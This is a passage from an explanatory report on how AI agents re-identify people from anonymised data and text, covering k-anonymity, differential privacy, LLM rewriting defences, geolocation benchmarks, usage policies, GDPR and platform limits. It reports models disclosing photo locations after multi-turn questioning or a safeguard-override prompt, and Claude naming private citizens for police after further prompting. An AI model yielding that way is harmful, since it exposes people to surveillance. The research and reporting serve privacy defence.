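| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With four or more ratings, GPT-5, Claude and the old method did about equally well. With two, GPT-5 did clearly better, but Claude did worse than the old method, and its results varied a lot between samples. Netflix's real dataset was also about 500 times larger than the one tested, so two ratings would fit many more people. The agents mainly reduced the skill needed, since they worked from a plain-English description of the task, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm.

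Search histories are closer to free text, and the agents put names to some of them much faster than people had. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 657,000 users under code numbers, and New York Times reporters traced one of the users. Ko and colleagues left out histories in which people had searched for their own names, then picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. From these, an agent named ten people whose public details fitted the searches. Nobody has confirmed the names, and the 40 histories were unusually revealing, so the result can't be applied to AOL's other users.

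FPF's *The Curse of Dimensionality*, by AOL's first chief privacy officer, similarly argues that experts can still protect data that is well structured or closely held, but that the risk multiplies when complex data is shared widely. Many people will have the same values in a table with three broad columns, while a long search history may match only one person.

Some structured data, such as phone location records, is also detailed enough that an agent can help identify the people in it. De Montjoye showed that these records single people out, but a searcher had no ready-made list of where everyone lives and works. In the Swiss experiment described in the first section, agents pieced together enough of that information from public sources to name many of the volunteers.

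Simpler tables are at risk because publishers chose their level of detail when each attempt to identify someone cost more. Wan and colleagues showed that a publisher can make data just vague enough that these attempts are unprofitable. Suppose a name is worth $100 to the searcher and an attempt costs $4. The chance of success must then be at most 4%, so each record has to match at least 25 people. If an agent using free sources cuts the cost to 40 cents, each record has to match at least 250 people, and a table published under the old assumption is too detailed.

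## Changing the data before anyone can analyse it

A publisher who protects a table by making it less precise may have to do so again each time attacks become easier. Some other ways of altering data limit what anyone can learn from it, no matter how easy analysis becomes.

### Hiding each person in a group

A table is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others in the details a searcher could look up elsewhere, such as postcode, age and sex. Publishers usually do this by replacing exact values with broader ones and dropping records that still stand out. This invented hospital table is 3-anonymous.

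| Postcode | Born | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204** | 1960s | Female | Breast cancer |
| 204** | 1960s | Female | Diabetes |
| 204** | 1960s | Female | Asthma |
| 204** | 1980s | Male | Depression |
| 204** | 1980s | Male | Depression |
| 204** | 1980s | Male | Depression |

Ruth Adler, whose full birth date identified her in the earlier example, could now be any of the three women. But a colleague who knows that she has neither diabetes nor asthma can still work out that she has breast cancer. Paul Brandt is one of the three men, who all have depression, so anyone who knows he was a patient can learn his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

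FPF describes two refinements. The first, l-diversity, requires at least l well-represented diagnoses in each group, so the group of men would fail. The second, t-closeness, requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. Neither stops Ruth's colleague, and a second release can also expose Ruth. If another hospital treated her too, and her group in its release had breast cancer, arthritis and migraine, breast cancer would be the only diagnosis in both her groups.

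A searcher who has only the table can't tell the three women apart, however much computing power they use. The protection fails when the searcher learns more about the women elsewhere, which used to take effort. An agent can look through Ruth's posts for signs of asthma in minutes, so the protection k-anonymity gives depends partly on how much effort such a search takes.

K-anonymity also works only for tables with few columns. Ten yes-or-no details have 1,024 possible combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so nearly everyone in a table of a million people could be unique. To make search histories k-anonymous, a publisher would have to blur them so much that they would be of little use to researchers.

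### Noise with a known limit

Even plain counts can expose someone. Suppose a hospital reports in May that 12 of its 200 nurses take antidepressants, and in June, after one nurse has left, that 11 of 199 do. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows who left learns that that nurse took them.

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to results before publication. The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's record. A publishing procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

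Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The publisher chooses the number ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The formula means that one person's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. It also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the record can't make any result less likely by more than that same factor.

At ε = 1 the factor is e, or about 2.7. Suppose a neighbour thinks a woman has an even chance of being in a clinic's database. A result published at ε = 1 can move the odds from 1:1 to at most 2.7:1, so he can be at most 73% sure she is in it, even if he already knows every other patient. At ε = 0.1 he can be at most 52% sure. At ε = 10 the limit is above 99.99%, so the guarantee gives her almost no protection.

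For a count, the noise can come from a Laplace distribution, in which an error becomes e^ε times less likely with each unit away from zero. One person changes a count by at most one, so their record changes the chance of any published number by at most that factor. At ε = 1, the average size of the error is 1, and 95% of errors are smaller than 3. Either the nurse or the noise might then explain a lower June figure for the hospital.

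The formula's protection doesn't depend on the searcher's effort or resources. If the hospital adds the noise correctly and keeps the original records secret, the protection holds even against someone with unlimited time, a future model, or a dataset published ten years from now. But it covers only what a person's own record reveals. If a study finds that smokers often get lung cancer, the neighbour can still draw conclusions about the health of a woman he has seen smoking.

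This protection makes the counts less accurate. An error of 3 hardly matters in a count of 12,000, but it can make a count of 4 useless. The privacy loss also adds up across releases. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 12, and e^12 is about 163,000. To keep the year's total at 1, the hospital would have to publish each count at ε = 1/12, and the average error would rise to 12, as large as the number of nurses it was counting in May.

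This drawback has become a political issue in the United States, where the Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reported in June that a new order banned the bureau from using noise to protect privacy. The bureau still has a legal duty of confidentiality, so it may have to withhold figures it could have published with noise. The Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that health researchers could lose data from the American Community Survey, a large household survey. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, officials conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish. In October, *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) still described changes to the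 census's privacy protection as proposed.

Differential privacy suits counts because each person barely affects them, but a woman's account of her divorce depends entirely on her. To satisfy the formula at ε = 1, the procedure would have to be almost as likely to publish the same text if she had never written her account, so the text could contain very little about her. Similarly, noise strong enough to hide the street in a single photograph would ruin the picture.

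### Guess, rewrite and repeat

Wen and Li found that masking names, the usual treatment for text, leaves most interviews exposed. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) instead used one language model to attack a text and another to repair it. The first model guesses the author's age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. The second receives these guesses and removes or generalises the passages that led to them. The process repeats on the edited text until the first model can't guess anything, or stops after a set number of rounds.

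The method can catch clues that contain no name. In one example, a Reddit user recalls walking over to see "left shark" live after final exams. Left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl half-time show in Glendale, Arizona. Masking software finds no place name to remove, but a model can infer where the author lived.

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on comments from 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker.

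| Version of the comments | Personal details guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After Microsoft's commercial masking tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of the loop | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

The guesses were important to the method, since an editor without them did worse after five rounds than the full loop did after two. The loop removed precise details better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still named the right country in 46.1%. In a separate study, 50 participants considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

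Some of the remaining guesses came from stereotypes. If someone writes about which shade of lipstick she likes, a model will guess that she is a woman even after the editor has removed every mention of her sex. The editor could prevent that only by changing what the text is about.

The loop stops when its own attacker runs out of guesses, and Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker, or one with more background knowledge, might still succeed. In these tests GPT-4 was both the attacker in the loop and the final judge, and it couldn't search the web. They also found that stronger models edit the text better, which helps people who haven't published yet.

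### Rewriting against an agent that searches

A paper from May 2026 adapted the loop to attackers with web access. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, considered it impractical to run a searching agent in every round. Their system, AURA, runs one only at the start:

1. **Find the risks.** An agent with web search tries to identify the speaker. A model turns the evidence it used into a list of risky kinds of detail, such as research area, software or career stage, and adds these to the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues used.
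2. **Mark the passages.** The guess-and-rewrite loop runs on the transcript with the longer list. AURA compares the result with the original and blanks out the passages that changed.
3. **Fill the gaps.** A model writes several sets of replacements. AURA sets aside those that are still too specific, if it can, and picks the one that leaks least. It considers lost content only to break ties.

The rest of the transcript stays word for word. In an invented example, a physicist describes using tabletop interferometry to detect weak fields. AURA rewrites this as scientific research on vibration noise in sensitive equipment, while the older loop reduces it to "a technical field".

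The test used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, all of which an agent had already traced to one person or a small group. Three models with web search, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then tried to do the same with the rewritten versions. To measure how useful the rewritten interviews remained, the researchers counted how many of 4,758 pairs another model could still recover. Each pair combined a fact about the speaker with something the speaker had said about AI.

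| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Fact pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Software masks names | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Loop by Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the original eight attributes | 8 to 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA with the longer list | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
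| Random word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

The ranges cover the three attackers. The last AURA row also covers three underlying models, while the row above it uses GPT-4.1.

Most of the privacy gain seems to come from the longer list of attributes, since AURA with only eight attributes protected people about as well as the older loop. This eight-attribute version kept more useful content than the older loop, but the advantage may be tiny, since its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

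Rewriting the interviews mostly loses facts about the speaker. With eight attributes, AURA preserved 95.1% of what people said about AI but only 75.3% of the facts about who they were. The rewritten interviews could therefore still be used to study how people in general use AI, but a study comparing nurses with teachers would lose much more information.

The random replacement method has a differential privacy guarantee, but its ε applies to each word separately. If the ε values add up as they do for repeated counts, a text of 1,000 words at ε = 10 has a total ε of 10,000, at which the formula guarantees practically nothing. The attackers failed because the replacements had turned the text into gibberish.

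AURA offers no formal guarantee, as Li and colleagues say. Even zero identifications in 53 interviews is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and models stronger than the three used as attackers already exist. The researchers advise publishers to test a release against several models and to tell participants about the remaining risk.

### Hiding a writer's habits

A language model can also rewrite a text to hide its author's style. The writer asks it to keep the meaning but use neutral wording, and it replaces her favourite words, punctuation and sentence patterns with its own. As described earlier, this made anonymous reviews much harder to attribute but barely helped with scientific papers. If she uses a chatbot, the company that runs it receives the original, so a model on her own computer is safer. In tests by Staab and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B anonymised text almost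 as well as GPT-4.

An author who can't be identified from one rewritten text may still be identifiable from a collection, because small habits that survive in each text add up. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with Reddit comments, in which software placed the true author among its top eight suspects 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

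Their own method summarises each post, has a language model write several new versions, and discards the half closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest by looking at the account as a whole. It divides the account's texts into two sets and gives each candidate a score, where lower is better:

score = α × (similarity to the author's other set) − (1 − α) × (similarity to other people's sets)

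The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between making the author's texts unlike one another and making them like other people's.

The researchers tested this on 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers. With a single rewritten Reddit post, the attribution software put the true author in its top eight 2.9% of the time, slightly less than the 3.2% expected from guessing. With 16 rewritten blog posts, it did so 61.4% of the time, about 19 times the guessing rate. Two older rewriting methods did worse, at 83.6% and 94.0%. With eight unprotected Reddit posts, the software put the true author in its top eight every time. The new method therefore slows the loss of anonymity as someone keeps posting, but doesn't stop it.

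In another test, the attackers compared rewritten tweets with signed articles by 500 journalists, as someone might when trying to identify the journalist behind an anonymous account. With the better version of the method, they placed the true author in the top eight less than 6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. But the researchers didn't test recent models that can recognise a writer from memory, and Ma and colleagues warn that private topics and events can survive the rewriting. Someone could still use those details to identify the author without analysing style.

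### Would everyone write alike?

If everyone passed their writing through the same few models, their styles might converge. That would help writers stay anonymous, because stylometry would have fewer differences to measure, but readers would lose some of the variety in how people write.

Arefin and Hammad (2026) tried to measure that loss in September, in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 neutralise the tweet histories of 250 people by making slang formal and generalising personal and cultural references. On average, two AI judges found that 94.8% of the histories kept their meaning. Claude then paraphrased a tweet for each person twice, once guided by the original history and once by the neutral one. The judges compared each paraphrase with a human-written version.

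With the original history, the two judges thought Claude's version suited the person better about half the time (49.7%). With the neutral history this fell to 13.0%, though the judges differed, at 22.4% and 3.6%. In a similar comparison by 15 postgraduate students, with the neutral text as a guide, 14 preferred the human version and none preferred the model's.

Software can therefore remove most of an author's voice from a tweet and keep its content. This doesn't show that the author is safe, because the researchers never tried to re-identify anyone. The software removed all the slang it had flagged, but 48.4% of the histories still contained details of the person's private life, down from 81.6%.

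Losing the author's voice does little harm to a referee's report, but an anonymous memoir or political essay may need a voice to persuade anybody, so its author has to choose between being recognisable and being dull. Neutral prose may also attract suspicion if only people with something to hide use it, though less so as more people use AI for ordinary writing.

The method of Ma and colleagues moves each account's writing towards that of other people, rather than giving every account the same style. As with deliberate imitation, a searcher may then attribute the text to one of those people. The researchers acknowledge this danger and advise extra safeguards where the group of users is small.

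### Text that is already out

Rewriting can't protect what someone has already published. A woman who starts rewriting her anonymous posts today to hide her style may still have ten years of older ones online, in archives and in AI training data. Even if her new posts are hard to connect to her, a searcher can still link the old ones to her signed work.

Rewriting text before release has a related weakness. A writer can use only the models available at the time, while a searcher can save a copy and try again with every later model. New information about her may also appear elsewhere and help the searcher. Better rewriting tools will protect only the text she hasn't yet released. A differentially private count doesn't become less safe as models improve or new information appears.

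### Invented records and controlled access

Synthetic data is meant to share the patterns in a dataset without the records. A publisher trains a model on the real data and releases artificial records generated by the model. But the model may have memorised unusual people, such as the only young patient in a county with a rare disease, and reproduce their details. Training it with differential privacy limits this risk however much effort an attacker makes, but also makes the synthetic data somewhat less accurate. Without differential privacy, failing to find copied records is weak evidence that there are none. FPF also warns that synthetic data can exaggerate biases in the original and miss details that researchers need.

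A controlled research environment leaves the data largely unaltered but restricts who can use it. Approved researchers typically work on the data holder's own computers, and staff check their results before release. An outsider with a cheap AI agent has no data to analyse, but this protection lasts only while access remains restricted. An approved researcher may still recognise someone in the data, and comparing counts published before and after a nurse left can still reveal information about that nurse.

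The restrictions may also keep out small newsrooms and others who want to check a published finding against the records. The data holder must decide whether researchers may use AI agents inside and, if so, whether those agents may search the web.

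## Limits set by AI companies and platforms

Most people who use AI to search other people's posts depend on an AI company to run the model that reads the posts and on a platform to store them. The AI company can train its model to withhold some answers, or watch accounts for signs of misuse. The platform can limit how many posts anyone collects, though nobody can alter posts that strangers have already copied. Any company that holds personal data can also store it in a way that leaves little to hand over.

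### How much should a model reveal?

The simplest limit is to never let a model identify where a photograph was taken or who wrote a text. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* that such blanket limits also block harmless requests. For example, people who post a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas presumably want others to know where they are, so refusing to name the place because someone is in the frame protects nobody. By contrast, revealing the exact location of a political protest in another picture could put the participants at risk.

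They base the distinction on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which says that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist, but not to her employer. The theory also explains why the woman with the health forum account could object if her employer read her posts, even though the forum is public. She wrote them for other patients, who used to be almost the only people with a reason to read them.

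For VLM-GeoPrivacy, a test by Yang and colleagues, human annotators decided whether a model should reveal the exact location of each of 1,200 real photographs, only the city or country, or nothing. They first answered six simpler questions, including how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer meant to show it, whether any faces were visible, and whether the photographer had probably overlooked a clue such as a small street sign. Drawing on privacy and human rights law, the researchers set a rule that models should normally reveal nothing if a photograph showed political protests, children or illegal acts. Two annotators labelled 200 photographs independently, and their agreement scored 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

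The researchers then tested 14 models, all now more than a year old. When they simply asked where a photograph came from, no model's answers matched the annotators' level for more than half of the photographs. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Right level | Too precise | Too vague | Gave a location when it should have given none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
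| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 67.5% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right at about the same rate, but when they were wrong, GPT-5 mostly revealed too much and Claude too little. Claude's caution made it much less useful, since it located only 10.1% of the photographs to within a kilometre, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5.

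Small changes in the conversation also removed much of the models' caution. When the researchers worked toward the location over several questions, o3 revealed a location for 99.2% of the photographs for which it should have given none. A prompt designed to override safeguards raised GPT-5's rate to 98.1%, but lowered o3's to 19.3%. The same problem occurs with text. In the AgentDoxx tests, an instruction to protect privacy stopped one model from naming anybody but did not stop another.

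The models did better with help. The best one picked the right level of disclosure for 66.6% of the photographs when it was given written guidelines and a choice of three answers. Showing GPT-5 three similar photographs with the correct answers cut its rate of revealing too much by 24.9%. So the models can recognise some of the norms that they don't follow in ordinary conversation.

A deeper problem is that contextual integrity also depends on who receives the information. The photograph doesn't show this, and a model can't verify who is asking. The footage of Cameroonian soldiers killing women and children showed an illegal act, so under the test's rule a model would reveal nothing about where it was filmed. Yet working out the location helped refute the government's denial. Revealing the location could help a journalist expose the soldiers, but it could also help the soldiers find whoever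 filmed them.

### What the rules forbid

AI companies also set rules for their users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a version of the company's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November. The new version mostly clarifies existing rules, using new examples based on misuse the company had seen, including surveillance. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. The table compares the two companies' policies.

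| Activity | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the person behind a pseudonym | Forbidden if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them | No specific rule, but a general ban on compromising people's privacy |
| Tracking or profiling | No tracking without consent, even from data collected earlier | No monitoring or profiling with private or sensitive information unless the person authorises it |
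| Recognising faces | No facial recognition to track people without consent | No face databases without consent, and no live remote identification in public places |
| Police and intelligence work | No use in decisions to investigate, charge or arrest, though some government contracts may set different limits | Allowed only after review and approval, with a ban on mass domestic surveillance |

Anthropic's rule on pseudonyms depends on the purpose of the search, and its surveillance rules make exceptions for journalism and for monitoring that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. This approach fits contextual integrity better than a blanket ban, but the company has to judge purposes that users can hide or lie about. The pseudonym rule also arguably doesn't cover an acquaintance who only wants to know who wrote a post and doesn't think of his curiosity as harmful. He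 may still break the rules if he looks further, because another clause forbids collecting private information, such as health data, without permission.

Anthropic's guidance for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, is stricter. It forbids having agents monitor someone's online activity without notice or consent, whatever the purpose, or use facial recognition websites.

Face recognition is easier to withhold than most of these uses because it is a distinct ability. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* described OpenAI's 2023 decision to withhold it from the public because some places require consent to use biometric data. But that decision wouldn't have stopped the Harvard students, who used a separate service to match faces.

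### What account monitoring catches

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iranian security agencies. One unit was part of an organisation that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The other used Claude to build tools, including one for identifying users of a messaging service. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many requests to write surveillance software.

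In other cases, a model replaced the staff whose limited number used to protect people. An operator whom Anthropic links to Chinese state intelligence ran four lines of work at once, compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians. Anthropic compared the result to the work of a team of analysts. In a separate Chinese operation, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

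These are the cases Anthropic found and chose to describe, so they can't show how much surveillance it missed. A ban may also come too late. A single subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The design avoided a legal requirement to get a court order for certain records. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs at the agency on locally installed models, so the ban stopped only further design work.

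### Why the steps look harmless

Refusals and monitoring work best when a request looks dangerous by itself. Requests to summarise someone's posts, search for similar profiles or rank the results do not look dangerous, and recruiters, librarians and market researchers make such requests every day. Lermen and colleagues built their matching system from steps like these, and doubt that AI companies can detect and block attempts at such matching.

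The effect of these safeguards is hard to measure. In one test, researchers had an agent try to identify 33 scientists from published interviews, and it gave no name for 22 of them. The researchers counted refusals together with cases in which the agent didn't know, so the figure doesn't measure how often a safeguard worked.

A company can learn more from an account's whole activity than from a single request. Comparing thousands of anonymous critics with a list of citizens looks more suspicious than comparing one profile with a job application. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch bulk searches than a stalker looking for one person. Even for bulk searches, the added cost may be small. If a banned user can replace an account for $20 and the company bans each account after 100 searches, the bans add 20 cents to a search that costs $4. To double the price, the company would have to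 ban each account after five searches, when it has little evidence of misuse.

Acting that early would also affect many innocent users, since false alarms outnumber correct ones when the people sought are rare. Those users need a way to appeal, but appealing can also reduce their privacy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that, from July, Anthropic could ask some people with flagged accounts for a selfie and a passport or driving licence. Anthropic said this applied to a small group and gave them an alternative to suspension. But someone who has asked a chatbot about an illness may not want to reveal her identity to the company that runs it.

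Some services pass prompts to an AI company without the customer's name. This makes it harder for the company to build a file on its users, but also harder for it to notice that one user has asked about a hundred strangers.

### Models that nobody watches

None of this applies to a model running on the searcher's own computer. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse some requests, but can't see how people use their copies, ban users or take the copies back. The remaining question is how much worse these models are than the ones companies control.

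*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Anthropic's models with open-weight ones on several tasks, including linking accounts on different platforms that belonged to the same invented person. On that task, Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well as the best models on the easy and medium cases but fell behind when the evidence was sparse or the person was careful.

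| Test | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Median error in locating a user's home from a week of tweets | 20.1 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |

Kimi K3, a free model, did worse than Anthropic's Mythos Preview but better than its Sonnet 5, so someone whom Anthropic bans can switch to Kimi K3 and lose only part of the ability. The account-linking test used artificial posts, which the researchers admit were not fully realistic, but the photographs and tweets were real.

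Limits on the best models still help in hard cases, and they may deter a casual searcher who wouldn't bother to install another model. They do little against an intelligence service with its own computers, as the Malian system shows.

### Making posts harder to collect

Companies that store people's posts can make them harder to collect for analysis, whichever AI model the collector uses. Lermen and colleagues suggest that these companies limit how much data one user can request in a given time (rate limiting), detect automated collection (scraping), and restrict bulk exports.

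Suppose a searcher wants to match a LinkedIn profile against 89,000 forum accounts, as in the largest test described earlier, and downloading each account's posts takes ten requests. If the forum limits each user account to 1,000 requests a day, collecting the posts would take almost two and a half years. A searcher who controlled 100 accounts could do it in about nine days, so the forum also needs to detect scraping. Neither measure helps much against someone who already has one account in mind. He needs ten requests, no more than an ordinary reader makes, and an agent can then look for the author elsewhere on the web.

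Platforms can therefore protect most users, whom nobody has singled out, better than they can protect a person who has already attracted attention.

The same limits get in the way of people who collect posts for good reasons. An archive that preserves a forum before it closes has to copy every page, so its traffic may look just like a data broker's. Researchers needed thousands of posting histories to measure how easily models can identify Reddit users. If a platform blocks all researchers, the public may not find out when the next model makes the platform's users easier to identify. A platform could make exceptions for approved researchers, but it would then decide who may study it, and it has an interest in turning away critics. It may also sell the data it denies to others, in which case the limit mainly keeps out people who don't pay.

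Limits cannot protect data that someone has already copied. In 2010, researchers released GeoText, a collection of tweets with code numbers in place of usernames. Sixteen years later, Anthropic gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 users in the collection and asked where each user lived. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one model chose a location within a kilometre of where they had sent most of their tweets.

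Anthropic examined how the models had done it:

- 95 users had mentioned something specific, such as a university hall, a street or a named venue.
- 17 had given themselves away through dialect, local events, sports teams or transit lines.
- The other 23 were probably lucky guesses at the centre of the right city.

The collection already contained the users' coordinates, which Anthropic hid from the models, so the test didn't expose anyone new. Anthropic also checked that the models hadn't memorised the collection. But many other old collections have no coordinates, and a platform that tightens its rules today can't get those collections back.

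### Data the company no longer holds

The location records in *Chatrie* came from Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had turned on. Google kept all the records in one central store until July 2025, when it moved them onto users' own devices and could therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for them.

Before the change, the records were stored centrally, and police could search those from 1,000 phones by sending Google one request. Now they have to obtain all 1,000 phones. An officer can still try to get the records from a suspect's phone, but has to know whose phone to look for.

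This is stronger than a refusal because it doesn't rely on the company's judgement or courage. Google doesn't have to decide whether a request is legitimate, and a court can't order it to search records it doesn't have. An AI company that refuses a powerful customer may face retaliation, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Users may lose little, since the U.S. Supreme Court observed that storing the history on a server rather than the phone "makes no real difference to the user".

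The police lose a source of evidence, since they relied on Google's central records to find a suspect in the Midlothian robbery. The Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work, so it is unclear how many crimes will now go unsolved.

Other companies could also store data on users' phones when only the user needs to see it. A social network that removes the coordinates from a photograph could delete its own copy of them too. But a forum can't store its posts only on their authors' phones, because strangers have to be able to read them. Google's change also covers only one of its services. Weather, fast-food and fitness apps collect locations too, and a police force or data broker may be able to get location records from them instead. The *Chatrie* ruling doesn't require other companies to follow Google, or Google to continue storing the records on people's phones.

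## Legal rules in place of practical difficulty

A law could require every company to do what Google did voluntarily with its users' location records. But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depends partly on practical difficulty. It protects only information about people whom somebody could identify, and the test for that includes how much work identifying them would take.

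### A law that measures effort

Under the GDPR, data is personal if the holder or someone else could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) quotes the factors that count, which include the cost of identification, the time it takes and the technology available when an organisation processes the data.

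Data that only an expensive investigation could connect to a person may therefore fall outside the law. If the investigation becomes cheap, the law starts to cover the data, even though neither has changed. Suppose a European university holds interviews with scientists and has deleted their names. In 2020, a skilled investigator might have needed days to identify one of the scientists. By the end of 2025, an AI agent could identify some of them in minutes. If the interviews are now personal data, the university needs a legal basis for keeping them and must tell the scientists what it does with them. The scientists can also ask for a copy and, in many cases, for deletion.

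This is close to what Surden wanted, since a legal duty begins roughly when the practical obstacle disappears. But somebody has to notice that it has disappeared, and the university, which makes the first assessment, has an interest in concluding that nothing has changed. It is also unclear how the test applies when an agent can identify only a few people in a collection, as with the 43 probable matches among Anthropic's 1,250 interviews. A holder can't easily tell in advance which interviews will be matched, so the safe course is to treat them all as personal data.

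The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities. An acquaintance who has an agent identify the woman behind a forum account, and tells nobody, probably breaks no data protection law.

### Website logs and a failed bank

The EU's Court of Justice applied the test to IP addresses in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The government couldn't tell from an address who had visited, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court ruled that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the provider's information, as German law seemed to allow after a cyberattack. It added that identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it, or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

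A dispute about a failed Spanish bank raised the opposite question, whether data stops being personal when its holder passes it on without the names. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular in 2017. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. After checking their identities, the SRB collected 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random code that only the SRB could connect to a name. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had valued the bank.

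Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient of personal data. The SRB replied that the coded comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data is personal for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. But it held that the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data arose when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the commenters at that point, so it had to name Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

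| Who holds the comments | Can the holder identify the authors? | Are they personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The SRB | Yes, with its key | Yes |
| Deloitte | Not with the codes alone | Only if it has other means that it is reasonably likely to use |
| A later recipient with such means | Yes, without the key | Yes |

The Court didn't have to decide whether Deloitte had other means of identifying people. Chiara infers that data is not personal for a recipient only if the sender's safeguards prevent identification, the recipient can't undo them or identify people in another way, and the recipient doesn't pass the data to somebody who can.

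Language models mainly affect whether people can be identified from what they write. Replacing a name with a random code protects a row in a table well, but it does little to hide the author of a comment that describes how she inherited her shares and what she did after losing them. Deloitte received comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had filtered and grouped, which probably made them harder to trace than raw interviews. A company that receives unedited text should be less confident that its copy is anonymous just because it lacks the key linking codes to names.

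### The Commission's definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding its own version of the ruling to the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reproduces the text. Information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

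In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, objected to the change. They argued in their statement, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide which pseudonymised data is no longer personal, since that power would allow the Commission to change the law's scope.

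Privacy World defended the proposal, with reservations. It argued that the Court has long judged identifiability from the position of the particular holder of the data, so the Commission was not building a new rule on one unusual case. It conceded that the sentence about later recipients could cause uncertainty and recommended rewording it. It also warned that a company can track and target someone through a persistent code without learning their name, and suggested that the new definition cover people whom a company can single out this way.

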